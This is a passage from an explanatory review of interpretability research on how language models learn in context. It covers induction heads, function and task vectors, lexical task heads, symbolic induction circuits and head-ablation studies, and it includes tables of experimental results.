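The 2022 study followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The best-known evidence is that, in models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same narrow window in which D rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and D stayed almost constant afterward. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their D never rose much.

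An induction circuit would produce this rise. It helps whenever a sequence repeats, and a token late in a text has more earlier text to match. The loss should therefore fall further at position 500 than at position 50. The rise may be abrupt because the previous-token head and the induction head are each of little use for matching without the other. In the two-layer models of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which had to find and copy items in artificial sequences, both kinds of head appeared together as the loss dropped.

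Changes in individual predictions also fit the formation of induction heads. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would predict "Dursley" because that had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The researchers then changed the architecture to make induction easier. They blended each key with the one before it:

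kⱼ′ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" contains information about the preceding token without help from an earlier head. One-layer models with smeared keys showed the rise in D, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from ablating heads one at a time in small attention-only models, which have no MLP blocks. This showed that almost all of D came from induction heads. The researchers kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed, so each ablation changed only the information those heads moved.

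For large models, the study relied partly on examples. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed both random-token tests and could also match patterns that were similar but not identical. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose meaning should come next. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the correct category.

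The last two arguments are theoretical. The first is that the known circuit could match by meaning if its queries and keys represented meaning instead of exact tokens. The second is that the measurements look alike across model sizes, and the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same. Olsson and colleagues rated their best evidence for each claim as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
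|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The ratings differ because ablation is easier to interpret without MLP blocks. In an attention-only model, earlier tokens can affect a prediction only through attention heads, and the heads' contributions to the logits are nearly additive. MLP blocks can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effect of removing one head may not equal its contribution. The researchers did not run ablations on their large models. In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still cite the attention-only models for the causal evidence, and note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP blocks.

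### A rule for arbitrary tokens

Induction heads became the standard example of a reusable part because their rule does not depend on which tokens appear. A table of common word pairs would help a model predict "York" after "New", but not the rest of an invented surname. The induction circuit handles both, as well as variable names in code, so it is a shared computation in the sense used earlier.

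The rule could cover many more tasks if it also extended to similar tokens. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a small model that had learned to match exact words. They retrained only the vectors that represent the cue words, leaving the attention heads unchanged. The task was to use a word such as "pleasant" to retrieve a label that the prompt had paired with a related word, such as "wonderful". Retraining raised accuracy from 36% to 100%. Accuracy fell to 47% when they replaced the information carried from the preceding token, so the model was still using the induction circuit.

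Inserting the retrained model's queries and keys into the original model also produced 100% accuracy, while inserting its values produced no improvement. A circuit for exact matching can therefore match by category if its inputs represent categories. However, looser matching made the model worse at finding an exact word when the prompt also paired related words with different labels. The experiment shows that a circuit can be extended this way, but not that large models learn to do so in ordinary training.

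Fedorchenko and Alumäe found that a language model uses induction heads in speech recognition, a task it had never trained on. They studied systems that join a speech encoder to a text-only language model. Both keep their original weights, and training adjusts only a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. They prevented the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from attending to the speech. The table shows the percentage of words transcribed wrongly, with ranges over three training runs.

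| Language model | Intact | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

For 64–76% of tokens, these heads' attention within the speech peaked on the word the model was about to write. We would expect this if the heads treat the recording as a first copy of the text and the transcript as a second. The evidence for a shared computation is good, though the small effect in Ministral suggests that other heads can do much of the same work. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) also reports similar distributions of prefix-matching heads for speech and text in a model that accepts both.

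### Co-occurrence and causation

Induction heads and the rise in D could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers through the residual stream, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that need several heads. Large models have more heads and so more room for such mechanisms. The timing is also less precise for large models, because the researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each. Even if induction heads caused the initial rise, other mechanisms could take over later while D stayed the same.

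Nor is the similar timing across model sizes strong evidence of a causal link. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before induction heads appear is approximately

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of texts in each training step and C is the length of each text in tokens. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Models with the same training set-up should therefore form induction heads at about the same time whatever their size. Aoyama and colleagues note that batch size has a similar effect on when attention heads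 that track syntax appear, so other mechanisms could follow the same schedule.

Fittschen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that an induction circuit improves prediction early in training. They trained a 127-million-parameter model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output layer and trained it on new English text. The model learned faster than one with random starting weights. Its advantage was largest while only it had induction heads, and shrank as the other model formed them.

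To test whether the circuit caused this advantage, the researchers copied only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a random model. After training on another 30 million words, this model had 79% of the full advantage. Copying the first layer and six random heads instead gave 37%. The first layer matters because its MLP block adds a constant vector that the previous-token heads need in order to attend by position. The researchers also built a circuit by hand, without copying any weights, and it gave the whole advantage, so knowledge of English in the copied weights cannot explain it. However, the study measured overall prediction error in a small model, not in-context learning, and the benefit was temporary.

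### Few-shot accuracy

The token-loss difference is also a poor substitute for accuracy on few-shot prompts. Olsson and colleagues found almost the same D, about 0.4 nats, in two-layer models and in the 13-billion-parameter model, although larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. Suppose a small model has losses of 4.0 and 3.6 at positions 50 and 500, while a large one has 2.5 and 2.1. Both have a D of 0.4, but the large model's loss is 1.5 nats lower at both positions.

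Most of the large models' advantage appeared within the first ten tokens of a text, so D mostly doesn't measure it. D also doesn't cover the capital-city prompt from the first section, which ends well before position 50. D can rise when a model gets worse. Removing most heads other than induction heads increased D in the small models, probably because this damaged ordinary prediction and left more room for the context to help.

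Finding out whether few-shot tasks depend on induction heads therefore requires measuring few-shot accuracy itself after removing these heads from larger models.

### Induction in newer architectures

Many recent models are hybrids, which alternate full attention layers with layers that need less computation. Some of these attend only to a short window of recent tokens, and some are recurrent, meaning that they update a running memory with each token. Cheng and colleagues found the same three operations in hybrids as in ordinary transformers. In the hybrids, the layers without full attention carried information about the preceding token into the keys, and the next full attention layer did the matching and copying. In hybrids with 79 million parameters, restoring the key undid 99% to 100% of the damage from disrupting the earlier step. Any part that moves information forward by one token can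 therefore take the place of a previous-token head.

But successful copying does not prove that a model has an induction circuit. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened the memory of the recurrent layer in a small hybrid model, it still recalled the right token, but mostly from that memory, and little information about the preceding token reached the keys. Mamba, a recurrent architecture with no attention heads, can also continue repeated sequences. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports similar internal states at matching points in these sequences, though Mamba needed longer contexts than transformers. Similar states are only weak evidence about the mechanism.

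The architecture may also affect where induction heads form. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek's models use, all the heads in a layer derive their keys and values largely from one compressed vector. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) found five induction heads, all in layer 12 of a 24-layer model with this kind of attention. They suggest that the shared vector forces the heads into one layer, but they studied only one model, with 114 million parameters, and did not ablate the heads. The heads' induction scores were also low, at 0.19 to 0.25, though they were measured on children's stories instead of random tokens.

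Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models an extra output component that can copy an earlier token directly. On a random 64-token sequence repeated once, their 1.7-billion-parameter models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. Yet their models with full attention layers copied better. They predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse on longer sequences. The number of induction heads in a model is therefore not a reliable measure of how well it copies.

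## Extracting a task representation and inserting it into another prompt

To complete the capital-city prompt from the first section, the model has to infer the task from the examples and apply it to a new country, which it can't do by copying. In 2023, two teams separated these steps by extracting a vector from the model's activity on few-shot prompts and inserting it into a prompt without examples. The model still performed the task. Todd and colleagues built their vector from the outputs of a few attention heads and called it a function vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson used the whole residual stream at one token and called the result a task vector (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023).

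### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on many few-shot prompts for antonyms, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then gave the model single words without examples and added this average at the same point. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contains some information about the task, but also whatever else the prompts have in common, such as their format.

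To isolate the useful part, the researchers looked at attention heads, since only these can move information from the examples to the last token. Let Pₜ be a set of few-shot prompts for task t that the model answers correctly, and let a(ℓ,j)(p) be the output of head j in layer ℓ at the last token of prompt p. The head's average output for the task is

āₜ(ℓ,j) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ a(ℓ,j)(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

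Next, they shuffled the outputs in the examples, giving prompts such as "hot → short, tall → cold, early →". The examples no longer demonstrate antonyms, so "late" becomes less likely. The researchers ran the model on each shuffled prompt p̃, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

CIE(ℓ,j) = P(y | p̃, with a(ℓ,j) set to āₜ(ℓ,j)) − P(y | p̃)

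Here y is the right answer and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If "late" has a probability of 5% after the shuffled prompt and 15% after the replacement (invented numbers), the head scores 0.10 on this prompt. Its final score, the average indirect effect, is the mean over all shuffled prompts and all tasks. A later study, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), averages over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each.

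The last step is to add up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, the set A:

vₜ = Σ āₜ(ℓ,j), summed over the heads in A

For GPT-J, A contains 10 of the model's 448 heads, mostly in the early and middle layers. From the last token, these heads attend mainly to the example outputs ("cold" and "short" in the antonym prompt). Induction heads have a similar attention pattern on few-shot prompts, but some of the ten do not attend the way induction heads do on other texts with repeated tokens.

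Every task uses the same list of heads, and only their average outputs differ. The heads are reused in the same role, conveying which task the examples demonstrate. However, the scoring method favours this finding, because averaging over tasks selects heads that matter for many of them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes choosing heads without patching, by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from their usual average.

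### Adding the vector to other prompts

Todd and colleagues tested six tasks in detail, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation. They added each task's vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on inputs that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
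|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

With the vector, GPT-J reached 48.2% accuracy on antonyms without examples, about twice its accuracy with the layer average. The vectors work better on shuffled prompts than on prompts without examples, probably because shuffled prompts already show the format and the kind of word that should come next.

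The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. The researchers gave GPT-J the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with various words in place of x. The model produced the antonym 67.7% of the time when they added the vector at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.3% without it. With the vector, the model produced the antonym 52.7% of the time even when the prompt ended with "can be understood as a synonym for". The French vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence as well as the word.

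These experiments show that a function vector can replace the examples, provided the rest of the model is intact. They do not show that few-shot prompting normally works through this vector alone, because the examples could also influence the answer by other routes. Testing whether the model needs the heads requires removing them. The experiments also provide little evidence about learning an unfamiliar task. GPT-J already has information about antonyms in its weights, so the vector only has to make the model use it. An arbitrary code that pairs colours with made-up words would be a harder case, because the vector would have to carry the code itself.

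### Replacing the residual stream at one token

Hendel and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that a model compresses the examples into one vector and then applies it without looking at them again. They write this as

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = 𝒜(S)

T is the model, S is the set of examples and x is the new input. 𝒜 is the computation in the first L layers that turns the examples into a vector θ, and f is the computation in the remaining layers that applies θ to x.

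In an ordinary run, the two stages mix. The arrow at the end of the prompt can attend to x while the early layers are forming θ, and the later layers can still attend to the examples. To prevent both, Hendel and colleagues first ran the model on the examples followed by an unrelated input, such as "Plum", and stored the residual stream at the final arrow after layer L as θ. They then ran the model on only x and an arrow, and replaced the residual stream at that arrow with θ.

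Across 18 tasks and seven models with up to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The best layer for the replacement was at a similar intermediate depth in every model.

They also tested whether the vector still dominates when the prompt contains examples of a different task. When LLaMA 7B was given examples of choosing the last item in a list, but the inserted vector came from the task of choosing the first, the model chose the first item 78% of the time. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model followed the vector 95% of the time. Inserting the vector erased the information about the examples that the arrow's representation held at layer L, but later layers could have attended to the examples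 again. The results suggest that this had little effect on the output.

### What the vector contains

A function vector might work simply by making certain answers more likely. Todd and colleagues examined this by passing vectors directly through GPT-J's output layer to see which tokens they promote. The capital-city vector promotes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", all possible answers. The antonym vector promotes words that suggest reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the French vector promotes mostly meaningless fragments.

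The researchers then constructed new vectors that promote the same 100 top tokens in the same proportions as the originals. The substitute for the antonym vector was 4.8% accurate, compared with 48.2% for the original. The substitute for the capital-city vector was 58.1% accurate, compared with 83.2%. Promoting plausible answers may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals, where the set of answers is small, but little of it for antonyms.

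An antonym vector also cannot work by shifting every word in a fixed direction. If adding a vector o to the representation of "hot" gave "cold", and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then adding it twice would change nothing, so o would be zero. The vector must instead trigger a computation whose result depends on the input. This fits the finding that function vectors have much less effect when researchers add them in late layers, where little computation remains.

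If function vectors trigger separate operations, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists of countries. From "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model can copy the first item, copy the last item or name the capital of the first country. They constructed a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last country:

v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

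GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% with ten examples of the task and 15% with a function vector extracted from those examples. Across eight combined tasks, the constructed vector did better than the extracted one on seven, and better than ten examples on three. The constructed vector failed on some tasks, with 6% accuracy for translating the last word into French and 7% for giving its antonym. Selecting an item and transforming it therefore seem to be partly separate operations that the model can recombine, but only for some transformations.

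### How the examples combine

A function vector summarizes the examples, but neither of the 2023 studies explained how the model forms it. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how this happens in Gemma 2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. They looked for circuits whose nodes are positions in the prompt. To remove an edge from one position to another, they replaced what the second position receives from the first, in every layer and head, with activity from a prompt of random words.

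The researchers first tested a circuit in which each example's input could influence only its own output, and the last token received information from the outputs of all the examples and the new input. This circuit kept at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalization and capital cities. To recover at least 90% on every task with ten examples, the researchers had to let some examples influence one another, mainly through edges from one input to the next or from one output to the next. The circuits chosen for the 2B model also recovered at least 90% in the 9B and 27B versions.

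The process therefore has two stages, which the researchers call contextualization and aggregation. During contextualization, the lower layers pass information between the examples. During aggregation, the middle and upper layers collect the results at the last token. The ten highest-scoring function-vector heads for each task mostly belong to the aggregation stage.

Bakalova and colleagues then tested what the last token receives by making it read from other prompts. Prompts with different examples of the same task worked equally well, so the last token receives information about the task that doesn't depend on the particular words. Prompts with mismatched pairs, such as "France → London", made the model fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, it kept more than 90% of its accuracy. For that task, it seems enough that the inputs are athletes and the outputs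 are sports, which may explain why random labels sometimes do little harm.

The aggregation stage also differs from ordinary induction, in which the last token would attend more to examples whose inputs resemble the new one. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers took the queries or keys for this stage from other prompts for the same task. They note that the heads could still match the separator before the answer with the same separator in each example.

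Passing information between examples matters most when some of them are ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same form in the present and the past, so "put → put" could be an example of either copying or the past-tense task. With seven such verbs among ten examples, Gemma 2 2B still gave the past tense 95% of the time. The circuit that processes each example separately did so only 56% of the time, and most of its errors were copies of the input. Adding several kinds of edges between examples raised its accuracy to 89.9%.

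Accuracy fell drastically when the last token attended to representations of the clear examples taken from a prompt that contained no ambiguous ones. The representation of a clear example such as "walk → walked" therefore has to depend on the ambiguous examples around it in order to outweigh them. Accuracy hardly changed when the representations of the ambiguous examples came from a prompt that contained no clear ones, so the experiments did not support the idea that these representations use the clear examples to identify the task as the past tense.

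### A weighted sum of examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, suggest how a clear example outweighs the others. They computed a function vector for each individual prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. They then prevented the last token from attending to any example except the i-th, which gave a separate vector vᵢ for that example. The full vector is approximately a weighted sum:

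v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weighted sum has one weight for each position in the prompt, and the weights are the same for every prompt in a batch. The mean cosine similarity between the sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured that task vectors also combine the examples linearly.

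A high cosine could partly reflect what all the vectors have in common, such as prompt format, so the insertion test is more informative. In the intact model, inserting the weighted sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vector gave.

The weights depend on how strongly the function-vector heads attend to each example. On ordinary prompts, these heads attend most to the most recent examples. On prompts that mix ambiguous and clear examples, they attend more to the clear ones, and contextualization, in which the examples influence one another, strengthens this effect. In one test with past-tense verbs, three of the ten examples were clear. Without contextualization, those three received 32% of the attention on the examples, close to the 30% that an equal split would give them. With it, they received 61%.

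Contextualization could improve a function vector by changing where the heads attend, through the queries and keys, or by changing what they collect, through the values. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking the queries and keys from one run and the values from another. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy that the resulting vector gives, where a is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model and 0 if they come from a model whose examples cannot influence one another, and b is the same for the values. The contribution of the queries and keys is

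φ = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

Suppose F(0,0) is 40%, F(1,0) is 60%, F(0,1) is 45% and F(1,1) is 70%. The queries and keys then contribute (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 points, and the values contribute (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points. In the experiments, the queries and keys usually contributed more than the values, and their contribution was more consistently positive. Changing the values sometimes made the vector worse.

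On most ambiguous tasks, the examples in the prompt supply the information that guides attention to the clear ones. When the researchers computed the last token's query from a prompt with unrelated examples, attention shifted towards the ambiguous examples. Changing only the new input mainly reduced the total attention on the examples. Capitalization was an exception, because there the new input had the larger effect on which examples the heads preferred.

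This account is more specific than "the model summarizes the examples", but it covers only part of the process. The sum describes how the function-vector heads combine information, and later layers may process the result in highly non-additive ways. The tasks were also all simple mappings from one short item to another.

### Where in the prompt the representation is usable

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that a vector built up from several examples does not grow steadily more useful over the course of the prompt. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:", and they extracted task vectors as Hendel's team had.

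Vectors taken from the colon just before an answer worked better as the number of examples increased. Vectors from most of the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break before "A", did not reliably make the model perform the task, even though the researchers searched for the best layer for each kind of token. Yet a linear classifier could use the model's activity at these same tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Information about the task was present throughout the prompt, but it was transferable only at certain points, mainly where the model was about to answer.

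The two measures differ because a classifier can pick up information that the model itself does not use. A vector inserted at "Q" can affect the answer only if a later token attends to that position and uses the information there, so a vector that fails to transfer may still contain the task in a form that works only in a longer prompt.

Transfer worked poorly on two of the 14 tasks, even at the final colon. In these tasks, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. More examples improved the models' ordinary accuracy, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of it. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate states, which a single vector may not capture. They also found that a vector's influence faded when the model had to complete several independent subtasks in a row. A single vector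 at one token therefore accounts well for some in-context tasks, but probably not for in-context learning in general.

### Instructions and examples

In 2025, Guy Davidson and colleagues tested whether an instruction such as "Give the antonym of the following word" produces a function vector through the same heads as a set of examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that they found function vectors from instructions depend on a mostly different set of heads. One might expect the same heads if a function vector represents the task itself, but some difference is unsurprising because the function-vector heads that Todd's team found attend mainly to the outputs of examples, and an instruction has no such outputs.

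The lexical study looked for a different kind of head, one that promotes a word describing the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "city" for capitals. It passed each head's output directly through the model's output layer and checked whether the ten most strongly promoted tokens included such a word. It counted a head as a lexical task head if they did on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" whether the prompt asks for a capital in words or shows examples. On prompts about which company makes a product, it promotes "companies".

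These are the heads mentioned in the first section. On average, the two prompt styles, instructions and examples, share 73% of them. To test whether the heads also have the same function in both styles, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style, scaled up the averages and inserted them into prompts that contained only the input, such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, although related tasks share many of the heads.

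This finding is compatible with Davidson's because the two methods select different heads. Todd's method selects heads whose output restores the right answer after shuffling, whether or not that output resembles any word, while the lexical method selects heads whose output resembles a description of the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical task heads were largely separate from the 20 highest-scoring function-vector heads. A model could therefore use different heads to identify the task from an instruction and from examples, but many of the same heads to represent the task in words. The study did not test whether function-vector heads send information to lexical task heads or whether the two work in parallel.

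Lexical task heads also matter more for some tasks than for others. Across the 17 tasks, inserting their outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance. For tasks near the bottom of this range, most of the relevant information must be elsewhere. The method can find only representations that translate into words, and it depends on the researchers' lists of descriptive words.

### Weak activation and failure

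Lexical task heads help explain why two prompts for the same task can produce very different accuracy. Prompts the model answered correctly activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts it answered incorrectly. Adding examples had a similar effect. On 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

Because these are correlations, the study also intervened on prompts that the model had answered wrongly. It replaced the heads' outputs with their average from successful prompts and scaled up the result, which corrected some of the answers. Other heads, called retrieval heads, promote the answer itself. After the change, more of them promoted the right answer, and they did so more strongly. This suggests that retrieval heads use a lexical task head's output to select which kind of fact to supply, and that some failures occur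 because that output is too weak.

A competing task can also weaken the signal. One prompt pairs Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asks about the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended task is to name the producer, so the correct answer is Dodge. But North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, and the model answered "America". Compared with prompts with clear examples, prompts with an ambiguous example like this one activated the heads for naming a producer less and the heads for naming a country more.

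Too much activation can make the output worse. In a test on code, moderately scaling the outputs of the heads for Python made the model write Python instead of JavaScript 90% of the time. With a larger scale, the model only repeated the word "Python".

### A three-stage circuit for abstract rules

Most of the tasks so far use knowledge from training, such as capitals or antonyms. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied a task that uses only the pattern in the prompt. Each example has two arbitrary words followed by a repeat of either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). After "cup lamp cup" and "tree road tree", the model should complete "fish coin" with "fish".

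Yang and colleagues had identified a circuit of attention heads for this task in 2025. It has three stages:

1. At the third word of each example, abstraction heads represent the word by its role, such as "the same as the first".
2. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of roles and predict that the first word should come next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word with that role in the new example and promote it.

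The second stage resembles ordinary induction but continues a pattern of roles instead of tokens. If the circuit works as described, the output of this stage should be useful in a prompt with completely different words. Wessel tested this by inserting the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with only one example. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule.

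| Model | No patch | Patch from a prompt that shares its words | Patch from a prompt with no words in common | Random heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the patch worked equally well whether or not the prompts shared any words. When they shared none, about two-thirds of the improvement remained in Gemma and about half in Qwen, so the heads' output in those models seems to combine an abstract rule with information about particular words. Llama is close to the ideal case of a shared computation, because the activity transfers fully between prompts that share only the rule and format.

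The later stages also work without any examples. Given only two words, Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Patching seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads, out of the model's 208 heads, raised this to 56%. Given the same two words, the model produced the first or the second depending on which rule the patched activity came from. However, the source prompt ended with the same two words, so the retrieval heads could have carried part of the answer. When only the retrieval heads were patched, the model followed the rule 18% of the time.

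Wessel also built a function vector for each rule from the 29 heads that mattered in Gemma. Adding the ABA vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads ablated, accuracy reached only 13%, so the vector depends on them to turn the rule into a word. Ablating the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy only to 65% for ABA and did not change it for ABB, so the vector seems to replace much of what those heads normally contribute. These results show how a model carries out the task more clearly than the original function-vector experiments did.

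However, the vector needed to be 25 times its natural size. Accuracy was only 2% at the natural size and 55% at ten times that size. Random vectors as large as the enlarged one did not help, so the direction matters. But adding such a large vector may create activity that never occurs in normal use. The patches between prompts are more convincing because they use activity at its natural strength.

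Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the signal in a circuit that already exists in the weights. The leading heads stayed largely the same from one example to ten in Gemma and Llama, though their order changed more in Qwen. The effect of Gemma's most important symbolic induction head grew about eightfold for the ABB rule. More examples also activate lexical task heads more strongly, so in both cases the improvement seems to come largely from stronger use of the same heads.

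In Gemma, the most important symbolic induction head and retrieval head for the ABA and ABB rules were also the most important for letter puzzles such as "a b c becomes a b d, so d e f becomes …", but the abstraction heads were different. A model might therefore use separate heads to recognize different kinds of pattern and the same heads to act on them. Wessel did not patch activity between the two tasks, which would test whether the shared heads use a common format.

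## Removing attention heads to see which ones in-context learning needs

To test whether a model relies on particular heads when the prompt contains examples, researchers remove either the induction heads or the heads used to compute a function vector, then measure few-shot accuracy. Inserting a function vector does not show that the model relies on the heads used to compute it.

### Removing the strongest induction heads

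Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ranked every attention head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by its prefix-matching score. They removed the top 1% or 3% by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 10 of 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

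Some of the tasks use labels that mean nothing outside the prompt. In one, the model must label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it is random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier") is "Bar". The table shows accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

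| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | 1% random | Top 3% of induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

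The researchers measured how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy on standard language tasks, compared with no examples. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On sentiment analysis, removing induction heads eliminated the improvement. But on hate-speech detection, it did not reduce the improvement considerably more than removing random heads did.

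Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether these heads matter because of where they attend. They left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, such as the labels that came after previous colons. On the letter task, doing this to the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing them did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking this attention in the top 3% lowered accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed.

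Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, though they note that other mechanisms may contribute. But function-vector heads also attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, which in these tasks are the labels, so blocking attention to the labels would disrupt these heads as well.

### Sparing one kind of head while removing the other

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. Of their 45 tasks, they used 26 to score function-vector heads and the other 19 to measure the effect of removing heads, so they did not evaluate heads on the tasks used to select them. Each prompt contained ten examples.

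The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores counted as induction heads, and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores counted as function-vector heads. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Removing many heads with high induction scores will therefore also remove some that contribute to function vectors.

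In their first experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed the 1% to 20% of heads that ranked highest on each score, replacing each head's output with its average on the tasks. Removing function-vector heads hurt in-context learning the most, but removing induction heads hurt it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing the two types became more similar, but the two sets of removed heads also overlapped more.

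The decisive experiment separated the two sets of heads further by excluding from each set the top 2% of heads in the other ranking. For example, to remove 5% of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B as induction heads, the researchers would go down the induction ranking until they had 51, skipping any of the roughly 20 heads that ranked highest for function vectors. They would choose function-vector heads the same way, with the rankings swapped.

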